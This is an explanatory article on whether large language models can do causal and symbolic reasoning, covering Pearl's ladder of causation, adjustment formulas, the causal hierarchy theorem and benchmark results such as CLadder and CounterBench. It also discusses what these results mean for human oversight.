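# Causal and symbolic reasoning in large language models, and the need for human oversight

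## What are causal and symbolic reasoning, and what is human oversight?

Causal reasoning means using stated or assumed relations of cause and effect to work out what an action would do, or what would have happened if things had been different. Doctors use it to choose treatments, and economists use it to estimate how a tax cut would affect employment. Symbolic reasoning means deriving conclusions by applying rules to the form of expressions, regardless of what their words mean, as in algebra and formal logic. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now used for work that needs both, including analyzing data for decisions and research. The question is whether further progress will let people be less involved in tasks that depend on causal knowledge.

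### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. Suppose a hospital records which patients received a treatment and which recovered.

| Rung | Activity | A question about the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | Do treated patients recover more often than untreated ones? |
| Intervention | Doing | Would more patients recover if doctors treated everyone? |
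| Counterfactual | Imagining | Would this patient, who went untreated and did not recover, have recovered with treatment? |

Pearl (2018) argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that information from a lower rung does not settle questions on a higher one. He gives the example of a shop that wants to know what doubling a price would do. Past sales data cannot answer this, because customers may react differently from how they did when the price rose before, under other market conditions. Experiments can answer it, but they cannot settle questions on the third rung, since nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same people without the drug. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that, for almost every system, data from one rung leave the answers on higher rungs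 undetermined, however much data there is.

The second and third rungs are easy to confuse. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a bet. A player who will win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly calls heads and loses. As a policy, calling heads does as well as calling tails, so the average effect of the choice is zero. But this coin landed tails, so calling tails would have won the player $10,000. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the distinction between the two rungs is unjustified. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) discusses his objection and offers a practical reason for keeping the distinction. Someone who knows only which variables affect which can often compute the effect of an action, while computing a counterfactual typically requires knowing the exact form of the causal laws.

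### Graphs, equations and interventions

So an analyst has to add something to the data, namely an account of what causes what. One common form is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In the hospital, suppose doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first. The graph then has three arrows:

severity → treatment, severity → recovery, treatment → recovery

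Leaving something out of the graph is also an assumption. This graph rules out any other common cause of treatment and recovery, such as family income.

A structural causal model goes further and gives an equation for each variable. Write S for severity, T for treatment (1 if treated, 0 if not), R for recovery, and U₁, U₂, U₃ for whatever else plays a part:

S = f(U₁)

T = g(S, U₂)

R = h(S, T, U₃)

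These equations are one-way assignments in which the right side determines the left. To work out the result of treating everybody, an analyst replaces the second equation with T = 1 and leaves the others alone. Pearl writes this operation as do(T = 1). It removes the arrow from severity to treatment, since doctors no longer choose whom to treat. P(R = 1 | T = 1) is the recovery rate among the patients doctors treated, while P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) is the rate if they treated everyone. The average treatment effect is P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) minus P(R = 1 | do(T = 0)).

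All this assumes that the remaining equations stay the same. Wang, Richardson and Robins call this assumption autonomy and warn that it can fail, for instance when receiving a drug changes patients' behavior in ways the model does not include.

Severity in this graph is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome that makes their association differ from the causal effect. An analyst can correct for this by comparing patients of equal severity, but should not hold every variable in the file constant. If the treatment works partly by lowering fever, then fever is a mediator, a step on the way from cause to effect, and comparing only patients with the same fever hides part of the benefit. Selecting on a collider, a common effect of two variables, is worse because it creates an association between them. Suppose a small ward admits people only for pneumonia or a broken leg, which are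 unrelated in the town at large. Any patient on the ward without a broken leg must have pneumonia, so among inpatients the two conditions appear to exclude each other.

### One treatment, two answers

In the hospital example, half of 1,000 patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
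|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Severe and mild patients both recover more often with the treatment, by ten percentage points. Yet the treatment looks harmful in the bottom row, which combines the two groups, where 58% of treated patients recover against 72% of untreated patients. The totals are misleading because four in five treated patients were severely ill to begin with. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

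If doctors treated everyone, half of the treated would be severe and half mild, so the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. If they treated no one, it would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. The average treatment effect is a gain of ten points, where the raw comparison gave a loss of fourteen. In general form, this calculation is the backdoor adjustment formula:

P(R = 1 | do(T = t)) = Σₛ P(R = 1 | T = t, S = s) × P(S = s)

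The raw comparison uses the same recovery rates within each group as the formula and differs only in how it weights them. It uses the share of severe cases among the treated (80%) and among the untreated (20%), while the formula uses the share among all patients (50%).

The formula is valid only if the variables an analyst adjusts for block every backdoor path and none of them is an effect of the treatment. A backdoor path is any route between treatment and outcome in the graph that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment, such as treatment ← severity → recovery. Adjusting for the middle variable blocks the path, unless that variable is a collider, in which case the path was already blocked and adjusting opens it. The formula also requires both treated and untreated patients at every level of severity.

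An adjustment can work even when nobody has measured the source of the confounding. In a model from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, some patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. Resistance improves survival and nearly always comes with hypertension, and doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with hypertension. About 74% of those who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would, so the raw figures make a harmful drug look beneficial. Adjusting for hypertension alone gives the correct 25% and 40%, because the only backdoor path runs through it.

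Identification means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available kind of data, given the assumed graph. Estimation is the next step, which means computing that quantity and its uncertainty from a finite sample. Pearl describes an "inference engine" that works in this order. It takes in a question, a set of assumptions and the data, derives a formula, and then produces a number. If no formula exists, it should exit with a failure message. The equivalent for a human analyst or an AI system is abstention, which means declining to give an answer that the data and assumptions do not support.

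When full identification fails, the data can sometimes still confine the answer to a range. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) deals with such cases, and the third-rung question about the hospital is one of them. Recovery rates of 50% with treatment and 40% without could mean that the treatment rescues ten severe patients in a hundred and harms none, or that it rescues fifty and harms forty. For a severe patient who went untreated and did not recover, the chance that treatment would have saved them could therefore lie anywhere from one in six to five in six, and enrolling more patients would not narrow the range.

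### The same table with a different story

Suppose the hospital staff had recorded severity a week after treatment began, and the treatment itself had made many patients worse. The numbers in the table stay the same, but the first arrow reverses and now runs from treatment to severity. Severity is then a mediator, so adjusting for it is an error. If there are no confounders, the raw loss of fourteen points is the true effect.

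No statistical test on the data in the table can choose between these two explanations. Pearl likewise observes that a graph of this shape, in which every pair of variables is linked, has no testable implications, and that the estimate depends entirely on the assumptions. Someone has to know when the staff measured severity, and that causal knowledge comes from outside the data.

A person or machine can have causal knowledge without being able to reason causally, or the reverse. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, contrasts knowing from common sense that a hot stove burns with applying a formal rule that holds for any variables, such as the rule that correlation does not necessarily imply causation. A system with only causal knowledge could repeat that smoking causes cancer but fail on problems with unfamiliar variables. One with only formal reasoning could apply the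 adjustment formula correctly to the wrong causal graph.

### Reasoning by form

Here is a short derivation. If the pump fails, the alarm sounds, and if the alarm sounds, the operator wakes. The operator did not wake, so the alarm did not sound, and so the pump did not fail. Both steps use the same rule: from "if P then Q" and "not Q", infer "not P".

The argument is equally valid with nonsense words. If the blick dorps, the fenk glims, and if the fenk glims, the sarn wexes. The sarn did not wex, so the fenk did not glim and the blick did not dorp. The reasoning is symbolic because a reader can check every step without knowing anything about blicks.

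The pump example also shows how deduction alone can go wrong about causes. The operator's sleeping is good evidence that the pump was working, but sedating the operator has no effect on the pump. Sedation is an intervention that replaces the rule connecting the alarm to waking, so the second premise no longer holds. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed scheme for making the reasoning of AI agents auditable, distinguishes deduction, which tests validity, from causal reasoning, which has to examine interventions, identification and assumptions.

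Computing an adjusted effect involves both causal and symbolic reasoning. The quantity is causal, and the choice of graph is a claim about the world. But once the graph is fixed, we can check for open backdoor paths by inspecting its arrows, and the formula works the same way if S, T and R stand for rainfall, fertiliser and crop yield. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives a rule-based procedure for harder cases. The procedure is complete, meaning that it finds a formula for the effect of an intervention whenever the graph permits one. An ordinary computer program can therefore do a good deal of causal reasoning if someone supplies the graph.

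### Language models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. It writes an answer by making these predictions one after another. A reasoning model is a language model with additional training in writing out intermediate steps, often at great length, before giving a final answer.

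An agent is a language model that acts over several steps, for example by running code or requesting experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines AI agents as systems that plan, adapt and interact with their surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Under that definition, having little or no oversight is part of what makes a system an agent.

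Researchers measure all of these with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a benchmark that closely follows the scheme above. Its software draws a causal graph, attaches equations to it, generates a table of data and has a language model write a story around the variables. The agent receives the story and the table but not the equations. It runs commands on a computer without internet access and saves its answer to a file. A scoring program then compares the answer with the truth implied by the hidden equations. If the graph does not identify the requested effect, the agent earns credit only by abstaining.

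A good score can still mislead because of contamination, which means that the model's training data included the test's items or patterns from the program that generates them. A model whose training text included the hospital example could reply "adjust for severity" from memory. Leban and colleagues generate new items so that models can't rely on memorised questions, but a model trained on output from the same generator could still have learned its patterns.

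A shortcut is a surface pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the reasoning the test is meant to measure, such as a phrase that appears mostly in questions whose answer is "no". Scores can also be inflated when one answer is more common than the others. Jin's benchmark Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations, and answering "it does not follow" every time is correct on about 85% of the test items.

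### Forms of oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people monitor, correct or stop a system. In the strict form, called a human in the loop, a person must approve or correct the system's output before it takes effect. In looser forms, the output takes effect automatically while someone watches the results and can halt the system, or someone inspects a sample of its decisions later. The companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles. This is a sensible distinction, because the ability to stop a system is of little use if nobody is in a position to notice when it should be stopped.

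In the hospital example, suppose an agent analyses the original records, finds that 58% of treated patients recovered against 72% of untreated patients, and proposes to withdraw the treatment. With a human in the loop, a statistician who knows that doctors treat the sickest patients first can reject the proposal before it harms patients. Under looser oversight, the hospital withdraws the treatment and overall recovery drops from 65% to 60%. Staff watching the figures might need months to tell a drop of that size from chance, and would then have to work out its cause. However, a reviewer who also takes the original figures at face value would approve the proposal, so the review would only delay the harm.

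Reducing human oversight of causal work could therefore mean either of two things. People could stop requiring a reviewer's approval because reviewers no longer catch enough errors to justify the wait, or they could give up any means of watching and stopping the system. A record of accurate answers might justify the first step but fall well short of justifying the second.

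## Can a system trained on text learn about cause and effect?

A language model learns statistical patterns in what people have written, and people write about causes. The usual argument that it cannot learn about cause and effect leaves this out. That argument is based on the fact that statistical patterns do not determine what causes what. The hospital's table, for instance, fits both a treatment that raises recovery by 10 percentage points and one that lowers it by 14, and a million more patients in the same proportions would not settle which is right.

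### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the hospital example is typical. They take the true structural causal model of a system and ask whether a different model could agree with it on every question on one rung of the ladder but disagree on a higher rung. If no such model exists, they say that the higher rung collapses to the lower one. If the second rung collapsed to the first, anyone who knew all the correlations could calculate the effect of any action. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, the models with a collapse form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

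Data about associations alone are never enough to answer every question about interventions. One of their examples uses two fair coins for each patient. In one world, the first coin decides who gets a treatment, the second decides who recovers, and the treatment does nothing. In the other world, patients get the treatment if their two coins match. They recover if the first coin lands heads, or if they are treated and their coins land tails then heads. That second case never occurs on its own, because patients with mismatched coins go untreated. The records from the two worlds therefore look identical, with half the patients recovering whether or not they were treated. But if doctors in the second world treated everyone, 75% would recover.

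The theorem assumes a finite number of variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops, but it allows hidden common causes. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) applies the same principle to models that describe a system in coarser terms, so the limit still applies when an analyst models "health" instead of individual symptoms.

None of these assumptions concerns the amount of data or the analyst's ability, so a larger language model faces the same limit as a smaller one, and so does a human statistician. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the theorem does not rule out causal inference. An analyst who adds a causal graph to the data can often get an answer. Sometimes a much more general assumption, such as that causal influences never cancel out exactly, is enough to recover parts of the graph from observational data. That would not help with the hospital's table, because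 every pair of variables in it is linked.

### Causal parrots

The theorem requires an analyst to bring causal assumptions to the data, which seems to mean that no amount of training data will make a language model capable of causal inference. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that this reasoning has a "loop hole" because the data may already contain those assumptions. For example, a researcher could discover that altitude lowers temperature by collecting and analysing readings from many cities and mountains, but a language model can get the same fact from an encyclopedia.

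They make this precise with a meta structural causal model, a model whose observational data contain the answers to interventional questions about another model. Their example starts from a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. A plausible explanation is that wealth increases both. Suppose that half of all countries are wealthy, and that a wealthy country has an even chance of high chocolate consumption and, independently, an even chance of many laureates, while poor countries have neither. Half of the countries with high chocolate consumption then have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. If a government made its citizens eat more chocolate, the chance of many laureates would stay at a quarter. Nobody could tell this from the consumption and prize figures alone. But the causal graph itself can also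 be observed, for example if somebody writes down "wealth increases both, and chocolate does not produce laureates". Anyone who reads that statement can work out the correct answer without intervening.

Zečević and colleagues therefore conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the answer appeared in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. They call such a model a "causal parrot". It also repeats falsehoods, since its training text may contain them.

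The conjecture remains unproven. The researchers say a proof would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the training text, show that those facts are the best answers under the training objective, and show that models give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or at least extremely difficult, and they tested only whether models give the right answers.

One result from Zečević and colleagues fits the conjecture badly. They asked models about causal chains among invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and GPT-4 answered every question correctly after seeing a few worked examples. It can hardly have memorised facts about things that were invented for the test. The worked examples may have given it a pattern to copy, as the researchers say of this method in general. But a system that learns the pattern "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes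 C" and applies it to unfamiliar words is doing simple symbolic reasoning. The conjecture is therefore more plausible as an account of models' causal knowledge than of their causal reasoning.

"Parroting" also understates what there is to learn from text. A report of a randomised trial gives the recovery rate among patients whom the researchers assigned to a treatment, which is information from the second rung. Accident reports discuss what would have happened if a valve had closed, and statistics textbooks explain when to adjust for a variable. People also acquire most of their causal knowledge this way rather than from trials of their own. But text has gaps. The medical literature may establish what a drug does in general, for example, but not include when the staff of a particular hospital recorded severity.

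### How Pearl's view changed

Judea Pearl, who devised the ladder, was for years one of the best-known sceptics. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he said that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting". In 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, he told XL Semanal that machines would not think like people until somebody taught them to understand cause and effect. Zečević and colleagues quote a social media post in which he called large models "castles in the air".

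ChatGPT made Pearl reconsider. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023) for *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said he had not taken into account that training text might itself contain causal information. The restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore", he said, because text can carry information from the second and third rungs. He had tried ChatGPT on one of his own puzzles, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if one of them had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT's answer was that the other soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and Pearl gave it an A+.

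But he did not think ChatGPT had its own causal model. He predicted that someone who gave it a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure would have to start prompting from scratch. He rated reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, somewhat higher, at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program trained this way learns the effects of moves it has tried, but he thought that without a causal model it could not infer anything about a move it had never tried or about the combined effect of two actions.

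In a more recent interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl says that language models do not violate the ladder's restrictions because they work from accounts that doctors, scientists and others have already interpreted, not from raw data. This is more accurate than his 2023 remark. The theorem still holds, but he has changed his view of what kind of data text is.

He still doubts that language models alone will reach general human-level intelligence, but he sees no obstacle to getting there by combining them with formal methods for reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals. He says the real test is to give a system raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments, and see whether it can do the work of a scientist. He thinks today's models would fail without access to articles on the Internet, but he offers no evidence for this in the interview.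 The test would also be hard to run as described, because a trained model has already learned from those articles. Researchers can approximate it by inventing variables that nobody has written about.

### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

All this concerns causal facts that others have already discovered. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a system that only watches during training can learn to discover new ones.

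They argue that it can. Suppose the training data show an expert working with many different systems, each time changing every variable in turn, noting what happens, and then using the results to reach some goal. A learner that has picked up this strategy by watching will also change every variable in turn when it meets an unfamiliar system. Its own actions then give it the interventional data that observation alone could not provide, so the causal hierarchy theorem's limit on learning from observation no longer applies.

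One experiment used a small simulated problem with five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every round. The agent had five steps to experiment and then had to make a given variable as large as possible. D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the tests it was on the strongest route to E, so the agent had to discover and use a link of a kind it had never seen. It came close to the best possible score. Its choices also matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied only on correlations. In another version, only five of ten variables mattered in any round, and a cue marked those five for the agent. It learned to experiment on just those, including in combinations absent from its training.

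Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. When given a few examples of experiments with explanations, it could apply the strategy to new cases.

The main condition is that the system can intervene when it is used. An agent that can run simulations or order laboratory tests meets this condition, but a chatbot given only old hospital records does not. In a follow-up experiment, observation alone was not enough. Other conditions are harder to meet in practice. In the formal argument, the agent can set every variable and see every result, but a hospital cannot choose how ill its patients are. The simulated agents also learned from unlimited, near-perfect demonstrations, whereas the scientific literature is messier and often omits failed experiments.

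### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions when that environment changes. This holds whether or not anyone designed the agent to learn such a model.

These changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding three to it. The theorem also covers mixtures, which select an intervention at random. For almost all decision problems of the relevant kind, if an agent's decisions are optimal after every such mixture, they reveal the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its payoff.

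The hospital can illustrate how the proof works. Suppose a system has to forecast whether a patient will recover, knowing nothing about the patient, and scores a point when it is right. Someone tells it that doctors will now treat everyone, and that an unrelated infection will prevent recovery in a randomly chosen share q of patients. The best forecast is "will recover" for as long as

(1 − q) × P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) > 1/2

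If doctors treat the sickest patients first, 70% of patients recover when everyone gets the treatment, so the forecast should change once q passes 29%. If the treatment makes patients sicker, 58% recover and the forecast should change once q passes 14%. When nobody gets the treatment, the corresponding points are 17% and 31%. An observer could therefore work out whether the treatment's true effect is plus 10 or minus 14 percentage points just by finding where the forecasts change. Richens and Everitt's proof uses such switching points to recover the whole causal model.

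Real agents are not optimal, and a second theorem covers agents that always do nearly as well as the best possible policy. An observer can recover an approximate causal model from such an agent, though the model may miss some of the weaker links. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. Conversely, a good enough causal model is sufficient for making good decisions after such changes.

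It is tempting to conclude that a capable language model must contain a causal model of the world. That would only follow if the model met the conditions, and there are good reasons to doubt that deployed models do:

- The agent must do well after every mixture of local interventions, and know which one has occurred. A finite set of tests cannot establish this.
- Its decisions must not affect the environment. Forecasting and diagnosis qualify, but choosing a treatment does not, and nor does most of what AI agents do when they run code or carry out experiments.
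- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. An agent that could succeed by always doing the same thing would have no need of a causal model.

The theorem is also a reason for caution. If robust decisions require a causal model, a system whose training data left the causal relations ambiguous cannot be robust. Richens and Everitt note that even an agent with enough data to learn every correlation between two variables generally still has to find out which one causes the other.

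*General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that if an agent acts on its environment and pursues a range of goals over several steps, an observer can work out from its behaviour the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to some other state. These probabilities contain less information than a full causal model. An agent might know that pressing a button turns on two lamps without knowing whether the first lamp switches on the second. The result does not apply to myopic agents, which aim only for the best immediate outcome of each action and can act optimally without learning these probabilities. An agent that carries out long projects is closer to meeting the conditions than a chatbot that answers single questions, but it would also have to succeed at a wide range of goals.

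In both theorems, "contains a model" means little more than that an observer could reconstruct a model from the agent's decisions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that one can regard even a bare policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing one. An agent could have a model in this sense and still give a wrong answer to a causal question asked in words.

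### What theory rules out, and for whom

Theory rules out getting causal answers from observational data without causal assumptions, for people as much as for machines. Pearl says in his conversation with the Peterman Post that a language model given raw data will face the same difficulty as anyone else. A statistician who knows when the hospital's staff measured severity could tell the model in one sentence.

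No theorem settles whether the model would then use the information correctly, or whether it would have noticed the information was missing and asked for it. Researchers can, however, test the sceptics' view. If models only repeat causal facts, they should do well on familiar subjects and badly on unfamiliar variables, and rewording a problem should lower their accuracy even when its causal structure stays the same. The early evidence favoured the sceptics. Knowledge of the world doesn't help on Corr2Cause, and the models that Jin and her colleagues tested on it did little better than chance. But those models date from 2023 or earlier, and none of the theorems implies that later ones must fail in the same way.

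## Do language models reason when they answer causal questions in words?

Scores on causal questions posed in words have risen a great deal since 2023. On CLadder, a widely used test that covers all three rungs of the ladder, the best models now get more than 90% right, while the earliest did little better than chance. But a simple program that doesn't use the causal graph gets 87%, so a high score is weak evidence of reasoning. On other tests, strong models are good at finding causes that a text describes but noticeably worse at working out what would have happened if events had gone differently.

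### From familiar variables to letters

Early tests mostly measured causal knowledge. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave models two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. GPT-4 picked the right direction 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than earlier algorithms. That would help an analyst draw a causal graph, but a model could answer correctly by repeating what people have written about altitude and temperature.

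Jin's Corr2Cause calls its variables A, B and C, so knowledge about particular causes and effects doesn't help. In a question of this kind, A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, no other variables are involved, and the model must decide whether A causes C. The answer is yes, because the only graph that fits has arrows from both A and B into C. Early models scored poorly. Further training on examples raised their scores, but Jin and her colleagues found that the trained models failed again when the questions had new wording or new variable names.

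*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that models also have trouble identifying causes in stories. Models tended to treat earlier events as causes of later ones. They did worse when a story presented events out of causal order, or when it contradicted what they had learned in training.

### How CLadder makes its questions

CLadder, which Jin, Chen and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that writes questions. It picks a causal graph, a type of question and a set of probabilities, computes the answer, and then turns all this into English using templates. Every answer is yes or no. This invented example follows the pattern of its questions about average treatment effects:

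> Training has a direct effect on confidence and promotion. Confidence has a direct effect on promotion. For employees without training, the probability of promotion is 35%. For employees with training, the probability of promotion is 52%. Will training increase the chance of promotion?

To answer properly, a model has to check whether anything causes both training and promotion. Nothing does, because confidence is a mediator. The raw difference of 17 points is therefore the true effect, and the answer is yes. If confident employees had been more likely to sign up for training, confidence would be a confounder and the two percentages would not be enough to answer the question.

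The program can write new questions, so a model cannot pass by memorising old ones. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used it to produce 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* and gave them to older and newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 55.5% right, GPT-4 71.0% and GPT-5.5 81.4%. GPT-5.5 reached 94.7% with its reasoning setting at medium, which let it work through intermediate steps before answering.

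GPT-5.5 with reasoning did equally well on unfamiliar subjects. It scored 94.1% on a published version of CLadder that replaces ordinary nouns with nonsense words, and 95.2% on one whose causal relations contradict common sense. If models only repeated causal facts from their training text, both scores should have been much lower.

### A program that scores 87% without the graph

However, nonsense words do not stop a model from exploiting patterns in the way CLadder builds its questions, and Clarke and colleagues found several such patterns. A model can nearly always answer questions about average treatment effects correctly by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This rule gives the right answer in the training example, but applying it to the hospital's raw totals would lead to the wrong conclusion that the treatment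 does harm. The rule works on CLadder because its generator hardly ever produces a question of this type in which the first two percentages suggest the opposite of the true effect.

The questions about colliders are easier still. They describe two causes of a common effect, like the pneumonia and broken legs on the small ward, and ask whether a correlation between the causes means that one affects the other. The right answer is always no, or yes if the question asks whether one does *not* affect the other. Each question gives the size of the correlation, but the answer never depends on it.

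To test how often such patterns alone lead to the right answer, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many small decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last percentages, and whether the text contained phrases such as "increase" or "instead of". It had no information about the graph. On questions held back from its training, it was right 86.8% of the time, better than GPT-5.5 without reasoning.

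| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The forest learned its rules from thousands of questions with answers. A language model could have learned them only if similar questions were in its training data. Clarke and colleagues think this is likely, because people have copied CLadder's published questions into many public repositories and more than 20 other evaluations have used them. They also cite a team that saw o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, produce CLadder-style text without being asked.

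A training experiment by Clarke and colleagues showed how little exposure to CLadder a model would need to score well on it. They took four open models that had probably never seen CLadder and that scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The largest model has roughly ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but they all improved at about the same rate, as one would expect if they were picking up simple patterns.

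Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely score highly because they have learned CLadder's surface patterns. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. GPT-5.5 with reasoning made about 520 mistakes on the 9,866 questions, and the random forest made about 1,300 on the same questions. Even if the forest also got every question that GPT-5.5 missed wrong, GPT-5.5 must have correctly answered at least 60% of the questions the forest failed, while a model that followed the forest's rules would have failed them all.

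The collider questions support the same conclusion. They contain the simplest pattern in the set, so a model that had absorbed CLadder's patterns should do best on them. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.5, got only 69.7% of them right with reasoning on, and GPT-5.2 got 58.6%. The results are reversed for deterministic counterfactuals, which ask whether an outcome would still have happened if one cause had been different, under rules that leave nothing to chance, as in Pearl's puzzle about the two soldiers. The forest did no better than guessing on these, while both reasoning models in the table got more than 93% right.

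The 87% baseline mainly shows that CLadder is a poor test of whether language models reason. The evidence here does not settle whether they do. Even a model that beats the baseline may not be reasoning, since a large language model can learn subtler patterns than a random forest with a few dozen inputs. Anyone who extrapolates CLadder's rising scores is partly extrapolating the models' familiarity with the test.

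### Deleting what the answer depends on

Clarke and colleagues also tested the models with information removed, first deleting the statement of background conditions, the description of the causal graph, or both. The scores of five frontier models fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. Since the graph is what makes an effect identifiable, they take this as evidence that the models were not doing formal causal reasoning even when they had the full information.

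This inference is weaker than it looks, because a model that used the graph when it had one could still score almost as well without it. Suppose the first two sentences of the example about training and promotion are deleted. The remaining facts are that 35% of employees without training get promoted and 52% of those with it, and the question is whether training increases the chance of promotion. A statistician would want to say that it depends on who signed up, but CLadder only accepts yes or no, and the best guess is still yes.

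Next, they removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. They had expected it to fall to 50%, because the remaining information was not enough to calculate the answers. But some questions can be answered without calculation. The collider questions have fixed answers, and in a graph where two causes share an effect, it is clear that neither cause influences the other. In one version of CLadder, the stories also have consistent directions of effect, so recognising the story is often enough to answer the question. A model with ordinary causal knowledge might guess some of these directions even if it had never seen CLadder.

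In their final test, they took first-rung questions about the overall probability of an outcome, deleted one word or word fragment at a time, and put each version to GPT-5.2 100 times. The model always answered one question correctly, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it answer wrongly almost every time. It answered another question, nearly identical apart from the variable names, correctly in only 8% of runs, but deleting any one of several unimportant words raised this to nearly 100%.

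A system that worked out the answer would not behave like this. However, Clarke and colleagues appear to have run the test with reasoning off. GPT-5.2 gets 74.9% of such questions right in that setting and 99.1% with reasoning on. The experiment is good evidence that a model forced to answer at once relies on incidental details of wording, but it doesn't show what happens when the same model can work through the steps.

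### The conflicting CounterBench scores

If models had learned to reason about causes, their skill should carry over to other tests. One such test is *CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, which has 1,200 counterfactual questions that a model must answer by formal rules. The variables have abstract names, so causal knowledge doesn't help. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes the earliest results on *CounterBench* as close to random.

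Clarke and colleagues report that this is still true. In their tests, the commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The four open models from the training experiment also scored about 50% at first, then between 59.2% and 71.5% after training on 4,000 CLadder examples. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the commercial models' high performance on CLadder does not generalise.

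Another team got very different results two months earlier. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, ran six frontier models on CounterBench for comparison with a benchmark of their own:

| Model | Clarke and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% (50.3% with reasoning) | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.3% (52.1% with reasoning) | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 85.7% |
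| GLM-5.1 | – | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | – | 76.7% |

The two teams' figures for GPT-5.5 differ by more than 30 points, so at least one of them does not measure what the model can do. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, which could limit a model with reasoning turned off, but that would not explain why turning reasoning on made no difference.

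The scores are also suspiciously uniform, all near 50%. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, scored 50.5% before its extra training, about the same as the strongest models of 2026. When a test is merely hard, better models usually do at least a little better on its easier questions. Such similar scores from weak and strong models suggest a problem in the set-up, perhaps in how the program read the models' answers or matched them to the answer key.

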